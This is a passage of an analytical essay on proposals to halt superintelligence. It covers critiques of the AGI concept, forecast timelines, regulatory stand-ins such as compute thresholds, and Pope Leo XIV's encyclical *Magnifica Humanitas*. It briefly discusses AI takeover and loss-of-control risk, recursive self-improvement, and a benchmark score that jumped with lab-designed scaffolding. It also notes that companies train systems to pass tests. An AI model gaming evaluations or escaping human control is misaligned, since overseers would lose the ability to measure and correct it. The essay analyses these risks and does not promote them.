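Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 writing is less dismissive than the slogan "AI as normal technology" suggests. Narayanan told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that mass unemployment and existential threats are "valid things to worry about" and that he is glad people study them. In their May essay, he and Kapoor warn that if policymakers do not invest heavily in resilience, they may be forced into extraordinary measures such as AI non-proliferation, which would be more onerous and less effective. They blame a sluggish federal government for the lack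 of investment. This is a real concession, because anyone whose plan depends on competent government has to explain what happens without it.

### AGI as a research goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, criticise the related concept of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The 16 researchers, from universities, companies and non-profits, are writing for other researchers, not for legislators. They identify six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse.

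One trap is an illusion of consensus, in which people who use the same term assume they share a goal, even though one wants a machine that thinks like a person and another wants a machine that does profitable work. A related trap is treating the choice of goal as purely technical. OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI, systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", makes economic value the measure of success, which is as much a political choice as an engineering one.

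Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call another trap "generality debt", meaning the use of the word "general" to postpone decisions about what a system is for. They list eight things machine learning researchers have meant by "general". A system might count as general because it performs many tasks, because people can train it for any task, or because it copes with data unlike anything in its training. The same system can pass one of these tests and fail the others. They say disagreements like these also affect the word "superintelligence".

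All this is good evidence that the concepts are contested, but it doesn't show that governments cannot use them. Privacy laws exist even though people disagree about what privacy means, and the paper itself cites an argument that this disagreement is desirable because it lets the concept adapt as technology changes.

The paper's argument counts against the companies at least as much as against their opponents. If nobody can say what superintelligence is, it is a poor target for a law and also a poor goal for OpenAI or Meta to spend a fortune on. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would replace AGI with many specific goals. If the field needs a single goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is hardly more precise than AGI.

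### Incoherent, unmeasurable or far off

Critics of the concept often make several claims at once, and these claims support different policies. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent or impossible", depending on the definition. The computer scientist Cal Newport focuses more on how far away it is. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) writes that nobody knows how to build such machines or whether they are possible, and that if they are, they are "many, many key technical innovations away".

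| Claim about superintelligence | What it means | What a government should do if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent | No possible machine would clearly qualify | Drop the word and regulate particular abilities and harms |
| Unmeasurable | A machine could qualify without anyone being able to tell | Use measurable stand-ins with a wide safety margin, or make developers prove safety |
| Far off | A machine could qualify, but not for decades | Fund safety research, watch for early signs and have a law ready |

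The charge that the concept is incoherent is the weakest objection. Intelligence has no single scale, but the usual definition of superintelligence doesn't need one. A machine that beat every expert at every kind of mental work would be a superintelligence however the tasks were weighted, just as a decathlete who wins all ten events is the best in the competition under any scoring system. The word "essentially" in that definition leaves some cases borderline, as the word "tall" does, but others are still clear.

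Narayanan and Kapoor's better argument is that people use tools, including AI, so each improvement in AI may also raise the human performance it is compared with. They also think that few tasks are like chess, where computation gives machines an overwhelming advantage. For example, they expect trained people with simple software to forecast elections nearly as accurately as possible. If most important tasks are like that, a machine could be the best at everything and still not be much better than people. This hypothesis is reasonable, but evidence could refute it, which would be impossible if the concept of superintelligence were incoherent.

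Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives soon, replied that evolution never selected humans for forecasting accuracy, so there is no reason to think humans are near the limit of how accurate forecasts can be. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they never meant a biological limit, since people forecast with polls, training and computers. That answers Alexander's point about evolution, but they have not established how close people with computers are to the limit.

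The objection that superintelligence can't be measured is much stronger. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose makers could be certain when it worked. They sort definitions of AGI into three types and find a fault in each. If a definition depends on AI's effects on the world, nobody can apply it until adoption is complete. If it depends on humanlike understanding inside the machine, nobody knows how to observe that. If it depends on test scores, companies will train their systems to do well on the tests.

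A result from September 2026 shows the problem with relying on test scores. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that humans can all solve. It reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around the model and, on the same day, 99.9% with software that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. OpenAI said that Astra had saturated the test. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, disputed that it was. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues were already sceptical of earlier ARC tests because the tests encouraged companies to chase the top score.

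One response is to stop looking for a single threshold. Sam Altman said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. Researchers at Google DeepMind have instead proposed six grades: "No AI", "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert", "Virtuoso" and "Superhuman". Grades describe partial progress better than a yes-or-no test does, but someone still has to choose the tasks used to assign them.

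Difficulty recognising superintelligence does not make it safe to pursue. If a dangerous system could exist without anyone recognising it, a government has more reason to keep developers well away from it and to put the burden of proof on them, as the *Statement on Superintelligence* does.

### Can a law use a vague word?

Legislators often use vague words. In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, argues that existing law applies to AI companies. She points out that product liability law covers defective goods, that companies must not act negligently or recklessly, and that consumer law forbids "unfair or deceptive" practices. People have already brought many lawsuits against AI companies on such grounds, and several judges have let them proceed past the first stage.

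Courts can even apply a central concept without agreeing on what it means. Chesterman quotes the philosopher John Dewey, who observed in 1926 that judges and legislators treated corporations as legal persons without an agreed theory of what a legal person was. Dewey added that theory had sometimes got in the way.

But courts apply most of these standards after something has gone wrong. A judge deciding whether a company was negligent can examine an actual injury, the precautions the company took and those it could have taken. A ban on superintelligence would have to stop people before there was any accident to examine. Under the Sanders bill, violators could also go to prison, and American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. A ban could therefore use a vague word to state its purpose, but using one to define the crime would be risky.

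Legislators solved a similar problem with drunk driving. "Drunk" is vague, so many countries set a limit on blood alcohol, which the police can measure. Some drivers are dangerous below the limit and a few may be fine above it, but the rule is clear. Compute thresholds are meant to give AI regulation a similarly measurable limit. Their main fault is that nobody knows how the risk from superintelligence rises with compute, whereas researchers do know how crash rates rise with blood alcohol.

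A better stand-in might be the ability that people fear. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks it is time to stop saying "AGI". She recommends naming a specific milestone, such as fully automated AI research, and explaining why it would change things. Regulators could track how much of a company's research its AI does, but only if the company gave them access. Narayanan and Kapoor also want early warning of recursive self-improvement, since they admit they could be wrong about it. They and supporters of a halt could agree on which warning signs to watch for, even if they disagreed about how to respond.

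### The cost of banning something impossible

Supporters of a conditional ban answer people who think superintelligence is impossible by comparing the ban to a law against perpetual-motion machines, which would harm nobody because nobody can build one. They argue that a ban would do almost no harm if superintelligence is impossible, and might save everyone if the sceptics are mistaken.

This argument works for a ban on superintelligence itself but is much weaker for the rules that would enforce the ban. MIRI's draft treaty and the pause in the Sanders bill would both restrict work that falls well short of superintelligence. If superintelligence turned out to be impossible, those rules would have needlessly stopped people from building ordinary, useful AI.

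*The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, Persuasion's reply to Andrea Miotti's call for a treaty, argues that the same AI that could design a deadly virus might also develop a vaccine against it, or even a universal vaccine that worked against natural viruses too. It goes too far in suggesting that a ban on superintelligence would block such vaccines, since the MIRI draft exempts specialised medical systems, though not general ones.

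Let *p* be the probability that superintelligence is possible and close enough for a ban to matter. Let *B* be the good the ban would do in that case, allowing for the chance that it fails, and let *c* be the cost of the ordinary research it prevents, which society pays in either case. The ban is worthwhile when:

*p* × *B* > *c*, which means *p* > *c* ÷ *B*

If the ban affects only superintelligence, *c* is close to zero and even a confirmed sceptic should accept it. If the lost research is instead worth 5% of *B*, the ban is worthwhile only for people who put *p* above 5%. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% could reasonably sign the *Statement on Superintelligence* and reject the treaty. The result depends on the quality of the estimates because, as with the cost of losing control in the game-theory model, a large enough *B* can justify almost any restriction.

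If superintelligence is 30 years away, a ban adopted now would prevent 30 years of ordinary research before it did any good. Governments would do better to wait, provided they could count on seeing the danger early enough to act.

### How near is it?

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It defines AGI strictly, as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming AGI arrived by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

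People often quote the 2050 date without its condition. Someone who held both median views would give AGI about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050:

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The forecast is also about AGI, so superintelligence could come later. But the institute itself has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Researchers who extrapolate from recent trends get much earlier dates. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project estimate that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, going from two days of skilled work to a year's work would take about seven doublings, or less than three years. The trend could slow, however, and a system that reached that point might not be an AGI, because a year-long software project is still one kind of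 work.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, so they need independent checking. The company also found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this combination, because they think that automating part of a process moves the bottleneck somewhere else. The early stage of recursive self-improvement might also look like this. The pace over the next year or two should help distinguish between these explanations.

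Some researchers doubt that the present approach will lead to superintelligence. Yann LeCun said in September 2026 that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Newport agrees that enlarging them won't be nearly enough, and dismisses the hope that they will design their own successors as a trope that futurists have repeated since Good's paper in the 1960s. The idea's age doesn't make it wrong, and Newport's dismissal is less persuasive than it would have been five years ago because AI now writes most of Anthropic's code. Newport could still be right that the present approach lacks something essential.

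Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, takes the opposite view. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes a post of his from late 2026 that begins "Superintelligence is arriving". Wang was apparently reacting to a claim by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the hardest open problems in mathematics. Nobody had verified the proof. Wang also said that forthcoming models could automate AI research and that people might lose control of the result. Meta is trying to build superintelligence, so Wang has unusual access to the evidence and a stake in how people interpret it.

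Informed estimates of when superintelligence will arrive range from a few years to several decades or never, so the claim that it is far off is too uncertain to justify doing nothing. That claim is a better argument for closely measuring the automation of AI research and deciding in advance what would trigger stricter rules.

### Which sceptical predictions have failed?

Narayanan and Kapoor deserve credit for making testable predictions. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI out-argued debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The persuasion prediction still holds on a strict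 reading, because giving money to a good cause is not quite acting against one's own interests when many donors are glad to have given. But anyone who took it to mean that expert persuaders would match AI was wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence about control has fared worse, as the Hugging Face attack showed. They also wrote in 2025 that the AI community was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's research figures cast doubt on that claim but don't yet disprove it.

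In August 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which they list in *At a glance* among their most important essays. The evidence comes from two case studies that Kirgis and colleagues described in July. They found that AI agents did all the engineering needed to investigate two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. The "yet" in the title is sensible, given the agents' success with the engineering.

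Enthusiasts have made bad predictions too. Yascha Mounk remembers someone who is now famous in Silicon Valley pointing at a green field in 2017 and saying that robots would be building skyscrapers there within eighteen months. Daniel Kokotajlo has a better record. In 2021 he described what AI would be like by 2026, and Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate". His predictions about AI's effects on society were mostly wrong, as he has conceded. His record supports their view that technical progress is easier to foresee than its consequences, but it also means that they should take his technical forecasts seriously, and he expects superintelligence soon.

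oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that the 2025 essay remains popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may well explain some of its readers. It has no bearing on whether adoption is slow, where the evidence still favours Narayanan and Kapoor.

### A "Super Intelligence" dialogue

Governments have begun to use the term "superintelligence" while researchers argue about whether to retire it. After Donald Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The United States said both sides had agreed to that name. China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", although China also said it valued the American use of the other name.

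The difference may be smaller than it looks, because Trump doesn't seem to use "superintelligence" the way researchers do. Common Dreams describes it as his term for artificial intelligence. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence fits that reading, since its audits and internal controls would apply to the companies' existing work.

This is the illusion of consensus that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warned about, though it can be useful in diplomacy. Two governments can agree to meet or set up a hotline for AI incidents without agreeing on a definition, but a treaty would need one. If American officials meant AI in general and Chinese officials meant a machine that outperforms all humans, both could promise restraint and expect different things. The governments planned their next exchange by November. To agree on limits, they would have to discuss things inspectors can count, such as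 chips and training runs, whatever they called the technology.

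## Pope Leo XIV's encyclical and the danger to human self-understanding

Most arguments for and against a halt depend on what superintelligence would do and how soon it could arrive. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) worries that things can go wrong earlier, when people begin to think of human beings as something to surpass. If he is right, even a superintelligence that killed nobody and obeyed every instruction could do serious harm.

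An encyclical is a letter from the pope to Catholics around the world, and often to other readers as well. CAFOD's *magnifica humanitas explained*, a guide from a Catholic aid agency, notes that Leo wrote this one for "all people of goodwill". An encyclical carries great authority within the Church, but no government has to follow it.

According to The Pillar's *‘Magnifica humanitas’*, a reader's guide, Leo signed the encyclical on 15 May 2026 and released it on 25 May. The signing fell on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Pope Leo XIII's response to the upheavals of the industrial age. That letter began Catholic social doctrine, a body of teaching on work, property and politics. Leo XIV regards AI as a comparable upheaval.

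In paragraph 4, Leo writes that technology has greatly improved living conditions over the centuries and is not in itself opposed to humanity. In paragraph 5, he objects that power over technology has shifted from states, which used to direct most innovation, to private companies, some of which have more resources than many governments. He wants regulation, but he also wants people to ask where they are going, because a society that only reacts to one emergency after another will have its direction determined by those emergencies.

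### From imitation to replacement

The encyclical's third chapter contains the argument most relevant to superintelligence. Leo begins it in paragraphs 98 and 99 by saying that AI imitates some functions of human intelligence but has no body, experience or conscience. It feels neither joy nor pain, and does not know from the inside what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. For example, a chatbot that has never missed anyone can still write a good letter of condolence.

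Some philosophers think that a machine could one day have experiences, and nobody has a reliable way to test whether one does. Leo's claim is therefore easier to defend for today's systems than for every possible successor. Even if the claim is true, the dangers that Yudkowsky and Soares describe remain. A chess program can win without knowing what winning feels like, and a superintelligence could take control of the world in the same way.

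The claim matters to Leo for a different reason: if a machine can have so much intelligence and still lack all these things, intelligence can't be the whole of what makes a person. In paragraphs 112 and 113, he warns that people who make intelligence absolute crowd out affection, will and relationship. If a hospital judged its nurses only by how quickly and accurately they assess patients, for example, a nurse who spent an hour with a frightened man would look inefficient, and a manager might eventually forget that the hour had any purpose.

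This is an example of the technocratic paradigm. Pope Francis made the phrase prominent in *Laudato si'* (2015), his encyclical on the environment, where he criticised the habit of treating the world as raw material to control. In 2023 he extended the criticism to AI, which he thought began from the idea of a human being without limits. Leo takes up the phrase in his third chapter, in the opening section on digital power.

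The companies' definitions give Leo some support. OpenAI's definition of AGI compares people with machines by the economic value of their work, and the usual definitions of superintelligence compare them only on cognitive tasks. Engineers may need such a narrow measure, and using one doesn't commit them to a view of human worth. The danger Leo has in mind arises when people forget that they chose the measure for convenience.

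Leo then turns to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, forgetfulness and perhaps death. He discusses it together with posthumanism, which gives human beings no special or permanent place. In paragraphs 115 to 117, he objects that transhumanism treats the person as something to be surpassed, and that this makes it easier to count some lives as worth less.

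His argument does not require anyone to be cruel. Suppose people come to believe that a capacity such as intelligence is what matters most in a human being, and that more of it is better. Someone with dementia then has less of what matters than her doctor, and an enhanced person has more than either. People can still treat the patient kindly, but they have lost their main reason for thinking that she counts as much as anyone else. When money is short, a health service might conclude that it should spend less on her.

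This has historical precedents. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also a leading member of Britain's Eugenics Society. In the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws, many of them because officials had ranked them by their supposed mental ability and judged them "feeble-minded".

But modern transhumanists generally want individuals to choose enhancement for themselves, whereas governments forced sterilisation on people. Wanting to improve an ability also doesn't imply contempt for those who lack it. Parents who teach a child to read don't think less of her younger brother who can't read yet. Leo's claim that transhumanism makes it *easier* to devalue people is therefore plausible, but only as a claim about a risk. Not everyone who hopes for a longer life or a better memory already devalues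 people.

### Why limits might be worth keeping

Leo argues in paragraphs 118 to 122 that compassion and love grow from human limits. That would be a reason not to escape every limit, even if everyone could escape together. A baby survives only because others care for it, and caring for it makes them parents. Friends learn whom they can trust when one of them falls ill. People who never needed anything from one another might be pleasant company, but it is hard to see what their loyalty would consist of.

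This is the most original part of his case and the easiest to overstate. Some limits destroy relationships. Dementia can leave a man unable to recognise his wife, and severe pain can leave a patient unable to think about anyone else. A child's illness may make her siblings more compassionate, but no decent person would withhold the cure for that reason. The argument works best against the idea that a life without any limits would be better in every way. It can't show that people should keep a particular limit, so anyone defending one has to explain what would be lost without it.

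Leo also offers an alternative to transhumanism, in a section headed "The authentic 'more than human': grace and Christian humanism". In Christian teaching, grace is God's free help, which people receive and cannot manufacture. So Leo does not think people should be content to stay as they are, but he thinks transhumanists have looked for something real in the wrong place.

In paragraph 126, Leo concludes that humanity must never be "replaced or surpassed". The "never" makes this stronger than the conditional prohibition in the *Statement on Superintelligence*.

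### A danger in the aim itself

If researchers solved alignment, Yudkowsky and Soares would lose most of their reason for a halt, and Bostrom's calculation would support launching at once. Leo's objection would still apply, because it concerns what people are trying to do, whether or not it leads to an accident.

The harm could also begin long before anyone built superintelligence. A company might train its staff to see customers as a set of tasks to automate. A student might stop learning to write because she expects a machine always to write better. Both could happen even if superintelligence is impossible, so Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about the concept barely weaken this argument for a halt, though they weaken many others.

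Leo's own premises create a tension in the argument, though, because they seem to imply that humanity is in no danger of being surpassed in any way that matters. If a person's worth doesn't depend on intelligence, a more intelligent machine would surpass people only at tasks, as a crane does at lifting.

Leo can answer that the danger lies in what people believe and how they act on it. A machine might be worth less than any person and still displace people, if enough managers, judges and voters treated its intelligence as a reason to defer to it. This seems the best reading of paragraph 126, since it fits what he writes about experience and conscience.

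If the danger lies in an attitude, however, a ban on superintelligence would not remove it, because people can hold the same attitude towards a much weaker system. Someone could also pursue superintelligence without that attitude. Amodei hopes that AI will cure diseases like the one that killed his father, which is a wish to help people rather than replace them. Leo could reply that a machine built for good reasons may still push people aside. But that would be a prediction about what superintelligence does, and it would need evidence.

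### Babel and Jerusalem

Leo opens the encyclical with two building projects from the Bible and returns to them in paragraphs 90 and 129. In Genesis, the people of Shinar build a city and a tower to reach the heavens because they want to make a name for themselves and are afraid of being scattered. Leo describes their project as "a single language, a single technology, a single direction". It ends with the people scattered and unable to understand one another.

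The other project is the rebuilding of Jerusalem's walls after the Babylonian exile. Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court, gets the king's permission to return and inspects the ruins in silence. He calls the families together, gives each a section of wall, listens to their concerns and deals with opposition. Priests, artisans and young people take part. For Leo, the most important difference is that the builders of Jerusalem put God at the centre. The chapter's closing title, "Two cities and two loves", recalls St Augustine, who wrote that love of self had made one city and love of God the other.

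Both groups are building something, so Leo is asking who takes part and for what purpose, not whether to give up technology. A few companies racing to build superintelligence on behalf of eight billion people look much like the builders of Babel. The Future of Life Institute's condition of strong public support would be an improvement, but approving a finished plan is still a smaller role than that of the families who each built part of the wall.

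The comparison is also awkward for some supporters of a halt. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a council of the United States and China would at first set one direction for every member. A treaty might be necessary anyway, but Leo's readers would have reason to ask for a wider council.

### What he asks for

In paragraphs 106 and 107, Leo asks for a slower pace at times and for politics able to slow things down. In paragraph 110, he writes that AI must be "disarmed". He does not ask for a ban on superintelligence in these paragraphs, and none of the encyclical's chapter or section headings mentions it. But in paragraphs 97 and 104, which he later cited himself, he writes that people are responsible for guiding and changing AI's applications and for refusing them when necessary.

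This is closest to a slowdown among the usual meanings of "halt", and it resembles what AI company employees requested in "Pacing the Frontier". The request for capable politics is more demanding than it sounds, because a government can't slow down an industry it doesn't understand and can't inspect, and Leo believes some companies now have more power to act than many states.

These requests are milder than the conclusion in paragraph 126. If humanity must never be surpassed, surpassing it slowly is no better than doing so quickly, and a ban would seem to follow. A supporter of the Sanders bill could quote paragraph 126, while Altman or Amodei could quote paragraphs 106 and 107. Leo may have left this gap on purpose, since he describes social doctrine in paragraph 3 as principles, criteria for judgement and guidelines for action, and popes usually leave lawmaking to others. His requests also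 make sense if "surpassed" refers to an attitude, because a society that takes its time is more likely to notice what it is giving up.

### An earlier warning about idols

The Vatican had discussed these ambitions more directly sixteen months earlier. *Antiqua et nova*, a note that two Vatican departments published in January 2025 under Pope Francis, describes AGI as a hypothetical system that could match or surpass human intelligence, and it mentions superintelligence by name. The note, which ranks below an encyclical, observes that some people are turning to AI in search of meaning and warns that putting a human creation in the place of God is idolatry.

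They add that AI may be more tempting than the idols in the Bible, which had mouths but could not speak, because AI at least appears to speak. They argue that people who worship AI are really worshipping humanity, since people built it and trained it on human writing, and that they become slaves to their own work.

A reader who doesn't believe in God can make some sense of the charge of idolatry, because people do sometimes obey their own creations, as when an official accepts a computer's decision that he could have overruled. But an unbeliever has no reason to think that anything has taken God's place, so the charge persuades mainly people who already share the faith, while Leo's worry about replacing people reaches a wider audience.

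The note also treats a person's worth as separate from their abilities, and gives an unborn child, an unconscious patient and a suffering old person as examples of people whose dignity is complete. Its discussion of autonomous weapons treats researchers' fears for the survival of whole regions or of humanity as serious.

### The meeting of 30 October 2026

The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's advisory body on bioethics, held a meeting on AI with the Future of Life Institute in October 2026. Stuart Russell and the institute's president, Max Tegmark, made appeals there, and Gary Marcus wrote about it in his "Report from the Vatican".

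In his address *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, Leo XIV (2026) told the participants that they seemed to share a certain unease about how AI was developing. He thought people recognised the right direction but were not doing enough to move in it. He then made five points.

1. The future of AI is not fixed, because it depends on human choices. People who see its development only as a race may forget those who are left behind.
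2. Machines are tools and not persons. Giving them rights or legal personality could hide human responsibility and leave victims facing "a faceless entity".
3. People must never delegate certain decisions. Those about life, freedom and the use of force need human control that is effective, informed and responsible.
4. AI should serve the common good, and its benefits should reach those most in need instead of a privileged few.
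5. The ethical principles are largely known already. What is missing, and perhaps most urgent, is institutions able to apply them, especially international ones.

Under the first point, Leo said that a reliable system serving people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. This is close to the first condition of the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It is also more ordinary than the encyclical's argument, because it depends on what the machine might do.

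The third point helps to explain what he means by "disarming" AI. He mentioned people who risk being reduced to a piece of data when their names end up on a list of suspects or in a border-control database. He also encouraged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Leo's willingness to call for a ban here makes it harder to attribute the milder language of paragraphs 106 and 107 to a pope's natural caution.

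Fifth, Leo wanted shared standards, independent oversight and clear responsibility, so that people could examine and challenge decisions about AI and victims could get a remedy. Amodei's proposals for evaluators and common safety standards would meet part of this. Leo's demands would not satisfy Yudkowsky and Soares, since victims must survive the harm to benefit from a remedy. But a treaty would need the same institutions, because MIRI's inspectors could not do their work without common standards and some independence from the governments they were inspecting.

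### Does the argument need God?

Leo believes that all people have equal dignity because God made each of them in his image, so no illness or failure can reduce anyone's worth. A reader who doesn't share this belief needs another reason to think that a person with severe brain damage counts as much as a physicist.

Many people who are not religious also believe that all humans have equal dignity. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) states in its first article that all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights, and it does not mention God. Anyone who accepts this can follow Leo's argument that making intelligence absolute risks devaluing people. People can also judge the value of needing one another from their own lives.

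The word "never" in paragraph 126 is harder to defend on these grounds. Someone who thinks only wellbeing matters, wherever it occurs, might accept replacing humanity with happier and more intelligent beings. To reject this, a person has to believe that human beings matter as human beings, not only for the happiness they experience. That belief can come from faith or from ordinary attachment to other people. Leo's claims about grace require God, but his case against treating people as obsolete can be made without them.

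### Does it condemn medicine?

Leo clearly doesn't want to condemn medicine, though a careless version of his argument would condemn much of it, since medicine has been pushing back human limits for centuries. In his October address, he quoted paragraph 161 of the encyclical, where he counts access to medical care among the benefits of innovation that justice now requires people to share.

People usually draw the line by allowing treatments that restore health and objecting to those that go beyond it. This works for setting a broken leg, but not so well for vaccines, which give a healthy child a resistance to measles she did not have before. It also does not settle what to do about ageing, which is normal and also the main cause of disease in rich countries.

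Leo's reasoning suggests a better test: how a treatment affects the standing of those who go without it. Vaccinating children does not lead anyone to see the unvaccinated as a lower form of life. An implant that greatly increased intelligence might, particularly if only the rich could buy it and employers began to expect it. By this test, slowing the decline of old age could be acceptable if the treatment were available to everyone.

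Leo's point about limits would still count against some of the lives Bostrom imagines, which last more than a thousand years. But it doesn't establish how long is too long. A person who lived to 120 in good health would still depend on others, lose people and die. Leo gives a reason to be wary of wanting no limit at all, but doctors can treat nearly all their patients without having to decide whether life should have a limit.

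### A machine that changes nobody's body

Transhumanists want to alter human beings, but a superintelligence in a data centre wouldn't change anyone's body or brain, so paragraphs 115 to 117 don't apply to it directly. To extend Leo's objection to such a machine, a reader has to show that it could damage people's view of themselves merely by existing, or by taking over what they do.

Turing's prediction that people would feel "greatly humbled" by more intelligent machines is an example of damage by comparison. The evidence from games is mixed. Chess is still enormously popular, and people still respect grandmasters even though a phone can beat them. But the Go champion Lee Sedol, who lost to a DeepMind program in 2016, retired three years later, partly because, he said, he could not be the best even if he became the top human player. People who live by excelling can lose a great deal when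 a machine does better, though those who play for enjoyment or company seem to lose little.

A superintelligence would outdo people in every intellectual activity at once. A Go champion who loses to a machine can take up something else, but a scientist in that world would have no other field in which people still led. But most people have never been the best at anything and still find their lives worthwhile. Perhaps humanity as a whole could do the same, though nobody has been able to test this.

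Replacement would do more obvious damage. People can ignore a chess program, but not a system that has taken their job or decides their criminal sentence. If nobody needed their work or judgement, they might reasonably conclude that they no longer mattered, even if a pope told them they had dignity. This is close to the gradual loss of control that Amadori and colleagues describe, but the harm to self-respect could come even if people kept the legal power to take back everything they had handed over.

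The two kinds of damage require different policies. If the trouble comes mainly from replacement, governments could prevent much of it by reserving certain decisions and kinds of work for people, as Leo proposes for decisions about life, freedom and force. They could do this even after someone built a superintelligence, provided it stayed under control. If the mere existence of a superior machine is enough to do the damage, the only remedy would be not to build it. Leo mostly asks for limits on how machines are used, but his statement that humanity must never be surpassed is easier to reconcile with not building a superior machine at all.

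## How religious and secular arguments differ

Leo XIV has made the most detailed religious argument about superintelligence, but a person's faith is a poor predictor of whether they want a halt. Stephen Fry, an atheist, signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, as did several evangelical leaders. Peter Thiel, a Christian and an influential Silicon Valley investor, thinks people who want to stop AI are unwittingly helping the Antichrist.

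### Believers who want restraint

The evangelicals who signed the Statement gave reasons that an atheist could accept. In the comments Hardin collected for its launch, Johnnie Moore wanted people to develop powerful AI tools rapidly. He objected only to autonomous machines smarter than humans, which he called "completely unnecessary" as well as dangerous and immoral. Walter Kim warned more mildly against racing to superintelligence without "clear and morally informed parameters", so he might accept building it within them. Neither man mentioned God, scripture or the soul. Mary Robinson, a politician, came closest to the pope's worry when she said the pursuit of superintelligence threatened "the very foundations of our common humanity".

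Peter Prove, who directs the international affairs commission of the World Council of Churches, also gave a practical reason. Ecumenical News' *Disarmament of artificial intelligence message by Pope Leo backed by ecumenical groups* quotes his LinkedIn post, which says developers should have built AGI in the equivalent of a level 4 biohazard laboratory, the kind used for the deadliest viruses. He hoped Leo could help slow a "mad rush into the unknown". Prove also insulted the industry's leaders in the post, and he was giving his own opinion rather than speaking for the Council.

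Two Catholic specialists interviewed by the reporter Gina Christian for *Experts* (2026) supported the companies' own calls for a slowdown. Matthew Harvey Sanders, whose firm makes a Catholic question-answering program, called the warnings "reasonable" and "overdue". Brian Patrick Green, a member of a Vatican working group on AI ethics, thought people should respect the judgement of those closest to the technology because they know best what it can do. A secular adviser might make the same appeal to expertise.

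Leaders of other faiths have joined broader declarations. Microsoft, IBM and the Vatican's Academy for Life were among the first to sign the Rome Call for AI Ethics, in 2020. Jewish and Muslim representatives signed in 2023, and Buddhist leaders did so at a meeting in Hiroshima in 2024. The Rome Call commits its signatories to principles such as transparency and responsibility, which is evidence that several religions agree on how people should use AI. It does not commit them to stop pursuing superintelligence, so it is not evidence that these religions favour a halt.

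Religious traditions can also be used to support both sides. In the Talmud, a rabbi named Rava creates an artificial man, and a colleague returns it to dust when it cannot speak. A reader could take this as a warning against making such beings, or as evidence that a pious man is allowed to try.

### Thiel and the Antichrist

In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a deceiver who rules the world shortly before Christ returns. Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September 2025. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), Thiel expects the Antichrist to talk about Armageddon constantly and to win power by promising "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's First Letter to the Thessalonians.

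1. Nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI make people afraid that the world will end.
2. No single country can stop all the others from developing such things, so frightened people accept a world authority that can.
3. An authority strong enough to stop research everywhere is strong enough to rule everyone.
4. Nobody outside it is left to resist, so a tyrant who took it over could keep power indefinitely.

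Thiel named Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as "legionnaires" of the Antichrist. Gizmodo quotes him describing the modern Antichrist as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". Yudkowsky is an odd choice because Thiel once funded his work. So is Bostrom, because in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he worried that a worldwide ban on AI might never end, which is close to Thiel's fear. However, he wrote in 2019 that civilisation might need effective global governance and intensive surveillance to survive some inventions.

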